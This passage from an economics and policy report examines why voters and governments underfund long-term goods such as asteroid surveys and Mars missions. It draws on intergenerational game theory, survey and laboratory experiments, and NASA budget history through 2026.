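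Guaranteed pensions have the opposite effect. If a constitution promised everyone the full pension whatever they had done, voters could no longer threaten to withhold it, and a selfish generation would invest nothing. A partial guarantee weakens the threat. If the law in the earlier example required a pension of at least 12, worth 18 to its recipients, a generation that did only what the law requires would end up with 106 instead of 100, so it would accept a forward investment of no more than 4. Private retirement accounts that later voters cannot touch would also weaken the link between pensions and investment.

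### Whether voters could keep such a bargain

The bargain requires voters to know what earlier generations did. Suppose they can see only that their parents' generation paid no pensions. That generation may have cheated, or it may have been justly punishing its own parents for failing to invest. Voters who cannot tell the difference cannot apply the rule. Rangel notes a proof by Venkataraman Bhaskar that cooperation in games of this kind disappears if each generation can observe only a fixed number of its predecessors and nobody chooses at random.

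Governments keep budget records, so a voter in 2066 could find out what the United States spent on asteroid searches in 2026. Agreeing on what the country should have spent would be much harder, so a generation that wanted to avoid paying pensions could always decide that its parents had invested too little.

Voters must also expect one another to follow the same rule, but nothing in the model ensures that they will. They might settle into paying for both goods, for pensions alone, or for neither. They could settle on a rule that punishes investment, and follow it even when the investment would benefit them directly. Rangel admits that public debate does not seem to connect pensions with the environment. He thinks this kind of connection is easier to see in families, where parents know that how they treat their children may affect who looks after them later.

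This is a serious weakness if the model is meant to explain why governments invest in the future at all. Congress paid for the Spaceguard asteroid survey even though no one had threatened its members' pensions. The model explains more convincingly why selfish voters would invest too little when they do not make the connection.

### What altruism changes

The effect of altruism depends on what people care about. Some may want their descendants to have a particular thing, such as clean rivers or a record of every dangerous asteroid. For them, providing it is like receiving a benefit themselves, so they will pay for some of it. But they will pay for less than would be best for all generations together, because each generation counts only its own satisfaction and ignores most of what later people gain.

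Other parents may care about their children's overall wellbeing, including their children's concern for the grandchildren, and so on through later generations. In a model by the economist Robert Barro, such a family behaves like one person who lives forever. The family takes every later benefit into account, so the funding problem disappears. Rangel thinks the evidence on how families share money fits the narrower kind of altruism better, though he says economists have not reached a consensus.

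Even the second kind might not satisfy the all-generations test. Suppose each generation gives its children's wellbeing half the weight of its own. The present generation would then give people five generations away, around 2182, one thirty-second of the weight it gives itself. A family could apply this weighting consistently and still spend far less on those people than the test requires.

### Why reciprocity cannot bind the first generation

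The philosopher Stephen Gardiner studies a harsher case, in which generations do not overlap and nobody can pay anyone a pension. Suppose each generation can spend 10 to give the next one 30. If they all do, every generation after the first ends up 20 better off than if none did. Every generation after the first would therefore prefer that all of them spend the money, but each does better by keeping its own 10, whatever the others do.

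As Gardiner (2006) argues in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, this problem is harder to solve than ordinary free riding. The first generation cannot gain from any agreement, because no earlier generation exists to pass it the benefit of 30. It also never meets the people it would benefit, so they cannot give it anything in return or set up a court to enforce its promises.

If the first generation refuses to pay, the second receives nothing and is in the same position, so it also refuses and passes the problem to the third. Even if the first generation had paid, a selfish second generation would already have its 30 and would have no reason to spend 10 on the third. In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, Gardiner therefore expects buck-passing unless something else, such as moral conviction, intervenes.

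Some philosophers think a different kind of reciprocity could help. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice* argues that people who have benefited from earlier generations can repay the debt by helping later ones. Taxpayers today have inherited vaccines, public science and a nearly complete catalogue of the largest asteroids, so they are not really in the position of the first generation. This is a good moral argument for investing, but a generation that ignores the debt suffers no penalty. The argument also gives less guidance on projects that nobody has started. For example, it leaves open whether inheriting a vaccine creates a duty to build a city on Mars.

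The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that a policy of zero investment follows only in models where generations don't overlap. Gardiner replies that overlap complicates the problem without solving it. Rangel's model suggests that each is partly right. Overlap helps only if the young can give the old something the old want. It makes pensions possible, and pensions can reward the first generation that invests. But when the forward good is all they decide on, Rangel's generations invest nothing, even though they overlap.

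Buck-passing also does more damage in some cases than in others. Gardiner distinguishes goods that benefit people now and burden later generations from goods that do the reverse. Burning fossil fuels is of the first kind, and delaying cuts makes the problem worse because the carbon dioxide accumulates. So is abandoning dead satellites in orbit, which saves a company money now but leaves later operators to avoid them. An asteroid search is of the second kind, and skipping it does not increase the number of asteroids.

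### Three reasons a generation might pass the buck

Gardiner's model assumes that people care only about what happens in their own time, but he doubts that this is literally true. He gives three reasons people might act as if it were, and each fits a different result on the report's tests for underinvestment.

People may be ruthless, caring only about their own interests, and so refuse projects that pass only the all-generations test. Or they may be shallow, mistaken about what is good for them. Then even projects that pass the own-interest test could go unfunded, and better information might help.

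Gardiner thinks the most important reason is that institutions fail to reflect concerns people actually have. Voters may be willing to pay for the sake of later generations, but elections and markets give them few ways to show it. Projects that pass the interest-plus-altruism test would then go unfunded even though most people would support them. Gardiner is optimistic that people have this concern or could develop it, but accepts that only evidence can settle the question.

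### Free riding between countries

A country could care deeply about its own descendants and still spend too little on reducing existential risks. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, argues that these risks demand cooperation between countries as well as generations. Gottlieb applies this point to space settlement and explains that reducing such a risk is a public good across both countries and generations. The country that pays also protects other countries, and most of the people it protects may not have been born yet.

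The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so it gets about 4 percent of the benefit to people alive today from a project that protects everyone equally. It would gain by paying for the project alone only if the total benefit to people alive today were more than about 25 times the cost. For a country with 1 percent of the world's people, that benefit would have to be more than 100 times the cost.

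The payer's share of the benefit is even smaller when later generations are included. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and is worth $10 billion to people alive now and $90 billion to later generations. Living Americans receive $400 million, or 0.4 percent of the total benefit. A government that represented only them would refuse to pay the full cost, even though the project is worth 100 times that much.

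Sharing the cost would solve this case. If countries paid in proportion to their populations, Americans would pay $40 million for a benefit of $400 million, and everyone else would get an equally good deal. But suppose the project were worth only $500 million to the living and $99.5 billion to later generations. Americans would then pay $40 million for a benefit of $20 million, and no selfish country would sign. A treaty can stop countries from free riding on each other, but it still depends on the living being willing to pay for people who are not yet born.

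A country's share of world population probably understates how willing a rich country is to act alone, because its people will pay more for safety. If an American life is valued at $11.8 million and the average life worldwide at $2 million, the United States would receive nearly a quarter of the benefit measured in dollars. It would gain by paying for any project worth at least a little over four times its cost to the world as a whole. This may help explain why American taxpayers fund most of the search for asteroids while other countries also benefit from the warnings.

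Gardiner warns against treating the whole problem as one between countries. That approach usually assumes that each government looks after its future citizens as well as its present ones, which he finds far-fetched. If governments look after only their present citizens, they could agree on a treaty that suits everyone alive and still leaves later generations badly off. The treaty might look like a success because it had solved the smaller problem, the one between countries.

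Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, adds another cause in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Companies and governments profit from powerful new technologies, but much of the benefit from making them safer goes to rivals and later generations. They may therefore develop dangerous abilities faster than defences against them. Leigh also cites the economist Charles Jones, who finds that spending 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI can be worthwhile even if we give no weight to future people. If that is right, selfishness towards later generations cannot fully explain low spending on AI safety.

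### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can all produce the same small budget, but they differ in what else one should see.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Voters link pensions to investment | Parties threaten pensions when governments neglect the future, and investment falls when pensions become guaranteed | Nobody makes the connection, and guarantees have no effect |
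| People care only about themselves | Spending stops where benefits to the living stop | People willingly pay for projects that bring them nothing |
| People misjudge their own interests | Support rises when they learn how a project would help them | Well-informed people still reject projects that would benefit them |
| Institutions ignore real concern | People say they would pay, budgets do not follow, and new institutions raise spending without any change in opinion | People vote against the spending when asked directly |
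| Countries free ride on each other | Large, rich countries pay most, and cost-sharing agreements raise spending | Countries neglect long-term projects at home just as badly |

If countries with generous pensions also spent more on science and the environment, that would be weak evidence for Rangel's theory, because rich countries can afford more of everything and people who care about their parents may also care about their grandchildren. A better test would follow a country before and after it guaranteed its pensions, and check whether forward investment fell relative to similar countries without the guarantee.

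Telling free riding apart from buck-passing requires projects that face only one of these obstacles. A sea wall that will protect a country's coast for a century provides much of its benefit decades later, but nearly all of it goes to that country. A network that detects disease outbreaks helps people within a year, but many of them live abroad. If governments build the walls and neglect the network, the main problem is probably free riding between countries. If they do the reverse, it is more likely to be buck-passing between generations.

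## Finding the cause in surveys, experiments and elections

A government that builds sea walls but neglects disease networks shows its own priorities, which may differ from its voters'. Voters may care little about later generations, or they may care but doubt that the government will deliver what it promises. Or politicians may win more votes with results that people can see before the next election. Researchers have looked for evidence in surveys, games played for small amounts of real money, and election results.

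### How many future lives people would trade for one today

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) asked about 3,000 American households to choose between imaginary government programmes. In one question, the government could afford either a programme that would save 100 people from pollution now or one that would save 200 people in 25 years, but not both. Interviewers then changed the number of future lives and asked again. They asked other households about delays of 5 to 100 years.

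The table shows how many future lives the median respondent treated as equal to one life today, and the yearly discount rate each answer implies.

| Delay | Future lives equal to one life today | Implied discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 18% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 100 years | 45 | 3.9% |

Responses varied widely around the median. With a delay of 100 years, 47 percent of respondents preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 later. At every delay, about 10 percent chose the future programme even when it saved fewer lives.

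Not everyone who always chose the present did so because they cared less about the future. In the Washington, D.C., survey, 31 percent of this group expected better technology to save people later, and 15 percent said the future was uncertain. Those people may value later lives as highly as anyone does but doubt that the programme is the only way to save them. Another 32 percent said one should live day by day, which sounds more like indifference.

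Other surveys produced very different numbers. Gottlieb reports that Johannesson and Johansson found ratios of up to 243 to 1 over a similar period, also by asking people to choose between programmes. Shane Frederick instead asked people to fill in how many future lives a later programme would have to save to be as good as one that saved 100 people now. The median answer was 324, or about 3.2 to 1. Several of his other versions showed no preference for the present generation.

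Frederick suspected that the choice questions encouraged people to discount later lives. People asked to choose between saving fewer lives now and more lives later may assume there is some reason to discount the later ones, since otherwise the question would be too easy. A fill-in-the-blank question doesn't suggest such a reason.

Research on other topics partly supports him. Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues asked people about money and air quality up to 50 years ahead in *How to measure time preferences*, and found that the size and order of the options could sway their choices. But people understood choice questions more easily than fill-in-the-blank questions, and answers to choice questions better predicted real behaviour such as smoking. So the lower ratio is not necessarily more accurate. Some people may write a number close to 100 because treating everyone equally is an easy answer.

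The gap is large enough to change a decision. Suppose a $1 billion project would save 2,000 lives a century from now. At 45 to 1, those lives count as 44 lives today, worth $311 million at $7 million each. At 3.2 to 1, they count as 625 lives, worth $4.4 billion. If a government relied on one of these surveys, the wording of the question would determine whether the project went ahead.

The two ratios also don't show how much of their own money people would give up, which the interest-plus-altruism test requires. The programmes in Cropper's surveys cost the same, so respondents were choosing how to spend money the government had already set aside.

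### Whether people see extinction as uniquely bad

Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people in the United States and Britain to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. According to Gottlieb, 83 percent ranked them in that order, from best to worst. When this group was asked which difference was greater, only 23.5 percent, or about one in five of all participants, chose the difference between 99 percent dying and everyone dying over the difference between no catastrophe and 99 percent dying.

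Someone who counts every possible future life equally should usually give the opposite answer. The last 1 percent of today's population is about 80 million people, but their deaths would also prevent every later generation from existing. Gottlieb sees the result as a sign that people are short-sighted about extinction.

That conclusion seems too strong. A person may believe that nobody loses by never existing and still care a great deal about the people who will be alive in 2182. Schubert and colleagues also found that more people judged extinction uniquely bad when prompted to consider the long-term consequences, so some people who weren't prompted had probably thought only about the immediate deaths. The study is therefore better evidence of weak support for a Mars settlement, whose main purpose is to prevent extinction, than of weak support for an asteroid search.

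### Distance in time and distance between people

Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, argues that people discount later generations because they feel little connection to them, not because of the delay. Impatience comes from having to wait, and nobody waits for something that will happen after their death. In one of his examples, a person chooses between a $50 meal tonight and a $100 meal after a year of unconscious sleep. The year would feel like a single night, so most of the usual impatience should disappear.

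On this view, concern should fall quickly over the first few generations, as grandchildren give way to strangers, and then level off. The falling discount rates in Cropper's surveys fit that pattern, but the five-year result does not. Respondents valued saving one person now as much as saving 2.3 people in five years, even though most of those 2.3 people are already alive and no more socially distant than the people saved today. Doubts about the forecast, or a feeling that the government should deal with today's problems first, would explain that result better than social distance.

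An experiment with real money varied both social distance and distance in time. People at one university divided $7 between themselves and a later participant, who would receive whatever they left plus 50 percent. They left less if the recipient came from another university than if the recipient worked at their own, and less if the recipient would take part six months later rather than the same day.

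*Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment* (Law, Amormino and colleagues, 2026) found the same mixture in a much larger sample of 5,801 students at 35 universities in 12 countries. Students who were more generous towards socially distant people tended to care more about future generations. So did students who were more patient about their own rewards, but the link was weaker. Greene seems to be right that social distance matters, though time probably matters too.

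This complicates the comparison between sea walls and disease networks. If voters care little about strangers, whether abroad or in the future, that one attitude could cause both free riding between countries and buck-passing between generations.

### A game about leaving something for the next group

People can give generous answers in a survey without giving up any money. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) paid people to play a game in which generous players earned less. Five players, recruited online, formed a "generation" and shared a pool of 100 units. Each could take up to 20 units, worth 5 cents each. If the group took 50 units or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group of five. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 percent chance of another.

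A player earned $1 for taking 20 units and 50 cents for taking a fair share of 10. Taking less earned no extra money for anyone in the same group, so a selfish player would always take 20.

Most players were not that selfish, since 68 percent took 10 units or fewer, but the pools still ran out. Hauser and colleagues started 20 pools, and 18 games continued to a second generation. Only four of those 18 groups left a full pool for the next generation, and no full pool reached the fourth generation.

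In another version, each player proposed an amount, and all five received the median, the middle proposal by size. Under this rule, every pool lasted until its game ended.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose cooperative players always take 10 and the rest take 20. Without a vote, one person who takes 20 pushes the total to 60 and destroys the pool, so all five must cooperate. If each player has a 68 percent chance of cooperating, the pool survives about 15 percent of the time (0.68⁵). With a median vote, only three players need to cooperate, so the pool's chance of surviving rises to about 81 percent even if nobody behaves differently.

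However, the share of cooperative players did rise, from 68 to 88 percent, which would raise the chance of saving the pool to 99 percent. Hauser and colleagues think some players were willing to hold back only if others did the same, and that the vote reassured them that nobody else in the group could take more.

The vote could not have worked if most players had been selfish, because they would have voted to take 20 units each. The result is good evidence that many people will give up a little money for strangers who come after them, but weaker evidence about larger sacrifices. Each 10-unit reduction in the limit on what a group could take cut the chance of saving the pool by about 15 percentage points, even with voting.

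Voting also failed when it did not bind everyone. In the partial version, three players received the median of their own proposals, while the other two took whatever they liked without knowing the result. In simulations of longer games that recombined the players' real decisions, 84 percent of the pools survived 15 generations under full voting, compared with 1.5 percent under partial voting. A 24 percent chance of failure in each generation is enough to produce the lower survival rate.

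Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which bound only some countries. Taxes within a country are closer to full voting, because everyone has to pay once the legislature approves a telescope. If voters resembled these players, a country should be able to fund projects for its own descendants fairly well and struggle mainly with projects that need other countries' help.

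*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) repeated the game with 415 new players and a limit of 40 units. Some players knew the limit, while others knew only that it lay between 30 and 50. Voting protected the pools in both cases. This makes the original result more credible, although the replication was not independent because Hauser worked on both studies.

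Balmford and colleagues also asked players how much they expected the others to take. Players' own decisions followed the average of those expected amounts when there was no vote, and the median when there was one. This fits the idea that many people will cooperate if they think the people who decide the outcome will too.

### The climate game

In an earlier experiment, Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, had groups invest money towards a shared target that represented preventing dangerous climate change. A group that missed its target would probably lose an extra sum of money. Players who kept their own money could enjoy it immediately, but the reward for reaching the target came the next day for some groups and seven weeks later for others. For the rest, it was money spent on planting trees, which would benefit many other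 people over several decades.

Seven of the ten groups with a next-day reward reached their target, compared with none of the 11 groups whose reward was trees. If the type of reward made no difference, a split that extreme would happen about once in 1,000 experiments.

The tree condition both delayed the reward and gave it to other people, so its failure could reflect selfishness more than impatience. The seven-week delay, which still rewarded the players themselves, had a weaker effect. This suggests that who received the benefit mattered a lot.

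The players cared somewhat about the trees. According to the University of British Columbia's press release, *Delayed gratification hurts climate change cooperation* (2013), many of them invested at first. Like the players in Hauser's unregulated game, they could not make the rest of the group contribute. A binding vote might have kept some groups from failing, although fewer people may have been willing to give up real money for trees than to leave units for the next players.

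### Doubt about whether the benefit will arrive

People can care about later generations and still refuse to pay for a project they expect to fail. *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) used a survey experiment to separate this doubt from impatience. Support for a policy fell when its benefits came later. Much of the drop came from uncertainty about whether the policy would work and whether later politicians would keep the promise. The experiment found little evidence that people were simply impatient.

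Those two doubts apply differently to different projects. A voter may trust astronomers to calculate an orbit but not trust Congress to fund a Mars settlement for a century. That distrust would be reasonable, since the settlement's funding would have to survive 25 presidential terms. Even if it had a 95 percent chance of surviving each term, it would have only a 28 percent chance of surviving all 25.

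In *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) measured how much certainty people demand about saving future lives. They asked 246 Americans to choose between saving one person now for sure and a 0 to 100 percent chance of saving ten people who would live between 100 and 100,000 years from now.

Someone who valued all lives equally and wanted to save as many as possible on average would choose the future people whenever the probability was above 10 percent. A participant who switched only at 75 percent would require 7.5 expected future lives to give up one certain life today. On average, participants demanded more certainty the further in the future the people lived.

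Part of this preference for the present may be ordinary caution, since many people prefer a sure thing to a gamble even when only their own money is at stake. In follow-up experiments, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues found that people's sense of certainty affected their concern for later generations, and not the other way round. But people also tolerated more uncertainty when the lives at risk were in the present, so doubt explains only some of the preference.

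Voters may also misjudge how much support there is for protecting future generations. *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations* (Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025) reports eight studies with 6,464 Americans. The policies ranged from official bodies that represent future citizens to seats in the legislature for younger people. Supporters of both main parties backed such measures, but people greatly underestimated how many others did. Learning the true level of support made them more supportive.

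Saying yes in a survey is much easier than paying a tax, so these answers don't prove that Americans would fund a telescope. The misjudgement could still hold back spending if many voters are like the players who cooperated only when they expected others to. Most people in a country could then be willing to pay but not support the spending, because each believes that most others are unwilling.

### What voters reward

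Even when a majority is willing to fund a long-term good, politicians also need to gain something by acting on its wishes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 spent on preparation prevented about $15 of future damage.

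Floods and storms are frequent, so much of that $15 would go to people who are already alive. Preparation therefore probably passes the own-interest test, and indifference to later generations cannot explain why voters fail to reward it. Voters may just not notice. A family remembers a relief cheque, but a flood wall that holds rarely makes the news. (Governments spent much less on preparation than on relief, so a small electoral reward for it would have been hard to detect.)

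An asteroid search has the same disadvantage to a greater degree. It will most likely find only asteroids that will not hit Earth, and a president who funds it may leave office before the telescope launches.

Elections do not always produce short-sighted policy, however. Jacobs (2004) points out in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Timing* that democracies differ widely in how much they invest. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, Belgium's public debt rose from 50 to 120 percent of national income, while Britain's fell from about 75 percent to less than 30. In the late 1990s, public spending on education ranged from 3.5 percent of GDP in Japan to 6.5 percent in Norway. Politicians in all four countries faced regular elections, so elections alone cannot explain the differences.

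These comparisons are weaker evidence about projects that take a century. Schools also please parents and teachers straight away, and a country with fewer children needs fewer schools. But the comparisons are still evidence against the idea that no elected government can plan beyond the next election. *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* (Ogami, 2024), a review of empirical and experimental research, similarly finds that short-termism depends on the circumstances in which voters and politicians make their choices.

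In a study of 128 countries, Hauser and colleagues found that more democratic countries tend to have more sustainable energy policies, even after they adjusted for income, education and corruption. Some other feature of those countries could have produced both the democracy and the policies, so the study does not show that one caused the other.

Their game may also make democracy look better than it is, because players voted directly on how much to leave. In real elections, people choose a representative who decides on thousands of issues. A voter who wants an asteroid telescope may still vote for a candidate who would cancel it, because they agree on taxes. Balmford and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Manfred Milinski and others in which electing representatives led to less cooperation.

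### From a dollar game to a century-long project

The games show most clearly how rules affect people who already have some concern for others. They are a poor guide to how much a country would sacrifice. A player who gives up 50 cents may not accept a tax of $62 a year, roughly what it would cost each American to launch the cargo and fuel for a Mars settlement. The next generation in Hauser's game was also made up of people already alive and playing the same game on the same website, who were much easier to imagine than a settler in 2150.

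The games also make a single failure permanent. That is realistic for a collapsed fishery, but later governments can usually restart a neglected asteroid search or settlement programme.

Hypothetical choices have the opposite weakness. They can ask about people 100 or even 100,000 years away, but nobody loses anything by answering carelessly. The ratios of 3.2, 45 and 243 to 1 cannot all describe the same settled attitude. Many people probably have no fixed view until someone asks them.

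Most of Hauser's players gave up money for later strangers, which is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to later generations. Equal concern is just as hard to find. Many people seem to be moderately concerned, but doubt about whether a programme will last can make their concern look much weaker than it is. Suppose a voter values a life a century from now at a third of a life today, and gives a settlement programme a 28 percent chance of lasting. To support it, that voter would need to expect about 11 future lives if it lasted for each life the same money could save today (3 ÷ 0.28). Someone who saw only the vote might conclude that the voter hardly cared about the future.

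Voters' doubts about whether later governments will follow through should matter less for an asteroid search. A space telescope can do most of its work in about five years, and the orbits it measures stay useful even if the next government loses interest. If voters say they want the search and it is still underfunded, those doubts are an unlikely reason. It is more likely that politicians get no reward for funding it.

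## What space budgets show about the cause

People often cite Apollo, the American programme that landed twelve astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, as proof that a democracy can invest in the far future. It took more than a decade, was very expensive and gave most taxpayers nothing they could use. Whether it shows that democracies can invest in the far future depends on why politicians funded it.

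### Apollo and the race with the Soviet Union

Casey Dreier, head of space policy at The Planetary Society, reconstructed Apollo's cost from NASA's old budget documents. The society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the total at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. According to Gottlieb, NASA's share of federal spending peaked at 4.4 percent in 1966 and had fallen to 0.5 percent by 2018.

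A project like Apollo costs most while engineers are developing the hardware and less once astronauts are flying it, so the fall in spending after 1966 doesn't by itself show that politicians lost interest. But Congress began cutting support for human spaceflight in 1965, and NASA later cancelled Apollo 18, 19 and 20. Taxpayers had already paid for most of the development by then, so each extra landing would have cost far less than the first. Anyone who valued exploration for its own sake, or for later generations, should have found those landings a bargain. NASA wrote in its 1973 budget proposal that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no more money.

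The main objective was to beat the Soviet Union. In April 1961, the month a Soviet cosmonaut became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked for a space programme with "dramatic results in which we could win". His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that great achievements in space bring prestige even if their scientific, commercial or military value is "marginal or economically unjustified".

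In *The Long Space Age*, MacDonald (2018), then an economist at NASA, describes Apollo as a signal, a costly action that gives other people reliable information. In 1957 a person in Ghana had little way of checking Soviet or American boasts, but anyone with the right radio could pick up Sputnik, the first satellite. MacDonald thinks Apollo's role as a signal explains why Kennedy offered to make the Moon landing a joint project with the Soviet Union, first in June 1961 and again in 1963. Kennedy had no special enthusiasm for space, and a shared landing could signal peace as effectively as a solo one could signal strength. Congress disagreed, barring joint work with communist countries and reducing its support.

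A theory that explains both racing the Soviets and working with them is hard to prove wrong. But in either case, the benefits Kennedy wanted were for people alive in the 1960s. Apollo is therefore good evidence that a democracy will pay for a huge project over several elections, but poor evidence that it will do so to benefit later generations.

Apollo's funding also did not depend on public approval of its cost. In a 1972 survey that Gottlieb cites, more than 60 percent of respondents thought the country was spending too much on space, and fewer than 10 percent thought it was spending too little. The race was over by then, so the survey doesn't measure opinion in 1961. Decades later, when the budget was much smaller, more than 30 percent still thought it was too much, and about 20 percent thought it was too little.

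### Why private patrons built observatories

Before rockets, Americans explored space through telescopes, and private donors paid for most of the big ones. MacDonald compiled the costs of 40 observatories and endowments from 1820 to 1940. Private money covered 96.6 percent of the total, which he puts at $9.7 billion when he scales each project's cost to the size of the 2015 economy. Scaling by workers' pay instead gives a total of $1.6 billion. The navy's observatory and one at the West Point military academy account for almost exactly the other 3.4 percent.

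Congress gave civilian astronomy little support. It refused President John Quincy Adams's 1825 request for a national observatory. In a 2017 interview rerun on Planetary Radio's *Space Policy Edition* (2026), MacDonald says politicians were still using Adams's talk of lighthouses in the sky as an insult decades later.

The two main motives MacDonald gives for paying for telescopes are real interest in the heavens and signalling. James Lick, the richest man in California, left 17.5 percent of his estate for the world's largest telescope on condition that he be buried under it. In Cincinnati, a lecturer urged citizens to show the Russian tsar that a free people could be patrons of science too. Citizens bought memberships at $25 each, which allowed them to look through the telescope.

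These donors produced public knowledge, but they also got a famous name, a tomb or a view of Saturn for themselves. This fits Rangel's prediction that people will pay more for a shared project when some of the benefit comes back to them. The prediction also fits Dreier's claim that wealthy donors rarely paid for the continuing science once the hardware was built. Cincinnati raised money for one of the largest telescopes in the world but none for research, and Harvard's observatory paid no salaries until a bequest in 1848.

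Some patrons may have cared about later generations too, since a good telescope can outlive its donor by a century, but the evidence on motives is mostly anecdotal. In a 2017 review of *The Long Space Age*, the economist Alexander Salter similarly complains that MacDonald applies his ideas about motives thoroughly to the Cold War but much less to the observatories.

Private patronage also had limits. Spread over 120 years, the $9.7 billion comes to about $81 million a year, well under 1 percent of NASA's current budget. The American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard ran into the same limit in the 1930s, when one of his rockets climbed 2.3 kilometres and his private backers encouraged him to go higher on the same budget. Wernher von Braun's team in Germany reached only 1.7 kilometres in 1934, but the army, its backer, responded with massive funding. Unlike a philanthropist, an army preparing for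 war had an urgent use for rockets.

### What people say they want from NASA

In July 2023 the Pew Research Center asked Americans which of NASA's goals should be top priorities. Sixty percent chose monitoring dangerous asteroids, 12 percent chose sending people to the Moon and 11 percent chose sending them to Mars, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025). NASA's budget looks almost like the reverse. Planetary defence received less than 1 percent of it in 2024, while Artemis, the programme to return astronauts to the Moon, received about 32 percent in 2026.

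This comparison is less damning than it looks, because a higher priority doesn't always need more money. A family can think fire insurance matters more than a holiday and still spend more on the holiday. The whole NEO Surveyor mission costs $1.2 billion, about as much as eight weeks of Artemis. Planetary defence could be fully funded and still be a tiny part of the budget.

But the telescope's low price makes its long delay harder to excuse. NASA postponed the launch to pay for other missions. A year later, the public ranked asteroid monitoring as the top goal, so voter indifference is a poor explanation for the delay.

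The poll is weak evidence about whether people care about later generations, since an asteroid could hit the people who answered it. Low support for Mars missions is also ambiguous, because it could come from indifference to the far future or from a sensible view that there are cheaper ways to protect it.

Pew's survey is also more than three years old. Since then, the asteroid 2024 YR4 has briefly looked dangerous and four astronauts have flown around the Moon. Either event could have changed people's minds. A Gallup poll around Apollo 11's fiftieth anniversary in 2019 found solid majorities for maintaining or increasing NASA's budget, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*, though Gallup suspected that the anniversary had increased support.

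Politicians risk little by ignoring support of this kind. Before the November 2026 midterms, Jack Kiraly wrote in The Planetary Society's *Space in the 2026 elections* that space policy would not decide a single race. His admission is telling because his job is to persuade politicians to care about space.

A visible threat can raise interest for a while without quickly bringing more funding. In February 2025, when the asteroid 2024 YR4 still looked dangerous, Jared Isaacman, who later became head of NASA, wrote that planetary defence seemed "disproportionately underfunded". Three months later, a NASA official told a House hearing about an idea for a new mission to Apophis, an asteroid that will pass very close to Earth in April 2029. NASA had looked for partners but found no way to fly the mission without significant money it didn't have.

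### The budgets of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the White House proposed cutting NASA's science programme by 47 percent. Congress rejected the proposal and in January 2026 approved $24.4 billion for NASA. The Planetary Society's *NASA is funded. Now what?* (2026) credits this outcome to a campaign the Society helped run. The campaign may have mattered, but the Society is judging its own work, and many legislators might have opposed the cuts anyway.

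In April 2026, days after NASA launched astronauts towards the Moon, the White House again proposed cutting the agency's budget. It requested $18.8 billion for 2027, with a 46 percent cut to science. The Planetary Society's *84 NASA missions at risk under new proposal* reports that the plan would cancel more than 50 missions, including some spacecraft that taxpayers had already paid for and that were still making discoveries.

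Committees in both chambers again resisted, though not equally. The figures in the table come from Marcia Smith's *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026), on the news site SpacePolicyOnline.

| Budget | NASA | Science | Science as a share of NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved for 2026 | $24.4 billion | $7.3 billion | 30% |
| White House request for 2027 | $18.8 billion | $3.9 billion | 21% |
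| House committee for 2027 | $24.4 billion | $6.0 billion | 25% |
| Senate subcommittee for 2027 | $24.9 billion | $7.4 billion | 30% |

None of these 2027 figures is final. In September Congress passed a stopgap law that keeps NASA at its 2026 level until 11 December (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). On 23 November the White House asked Congress to add $2 billion for Artemis to the next stopgap. The aim is to land Americans on the Moon in 2028, before Chinese astronauts arrive and before President Trump leaves office, according to Smith's *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (2026). Congress had not decided as of 24 November.

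### Mars Sample Return and research grants

Mars Sample Return was a plan to bring to Earth the rocks that NASA's Perseverance rover is collecting on Mars. In 2023 an independent review for NASA estimated its cost at $8–11 billion, far more than earlier estimates. In 2025 the White House proposed ending it, and Congress saved most other science missions but not the existing plan.

In November 2026 the Senate subcommittee told NASA to make the mission part of its programme for sending people to the Moon and Mars, as "a proving ground for human exploration", instead of running it as a separate science project. Later generations would learn just as much from the rocks either way, but the senators evidently found practice for a human landing a more persuasive reason to pay for the mission than geology.

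A less cynical reading is that supporters of the science may have attached it to a popular programme because that was the only way to save it. Waiting may also do little harm to later generations, since rocks sealed in tubes on Mars should keep for decades. Even a legislator who gave full weight to future people's interests could have voted to wait for a cheaper plan than the $11 billion one.

By late September 2026, NASA had awarded 1,188 new grants for basic research that year, about 15 percent fewer than usual and on course for the fewest in 15 years. Yet Congress had kept funding steady, and The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, September 2026* (2026) reports that NASA spent the money. The typical grant had become larger, apparently because NASA was paying for future years in advance.

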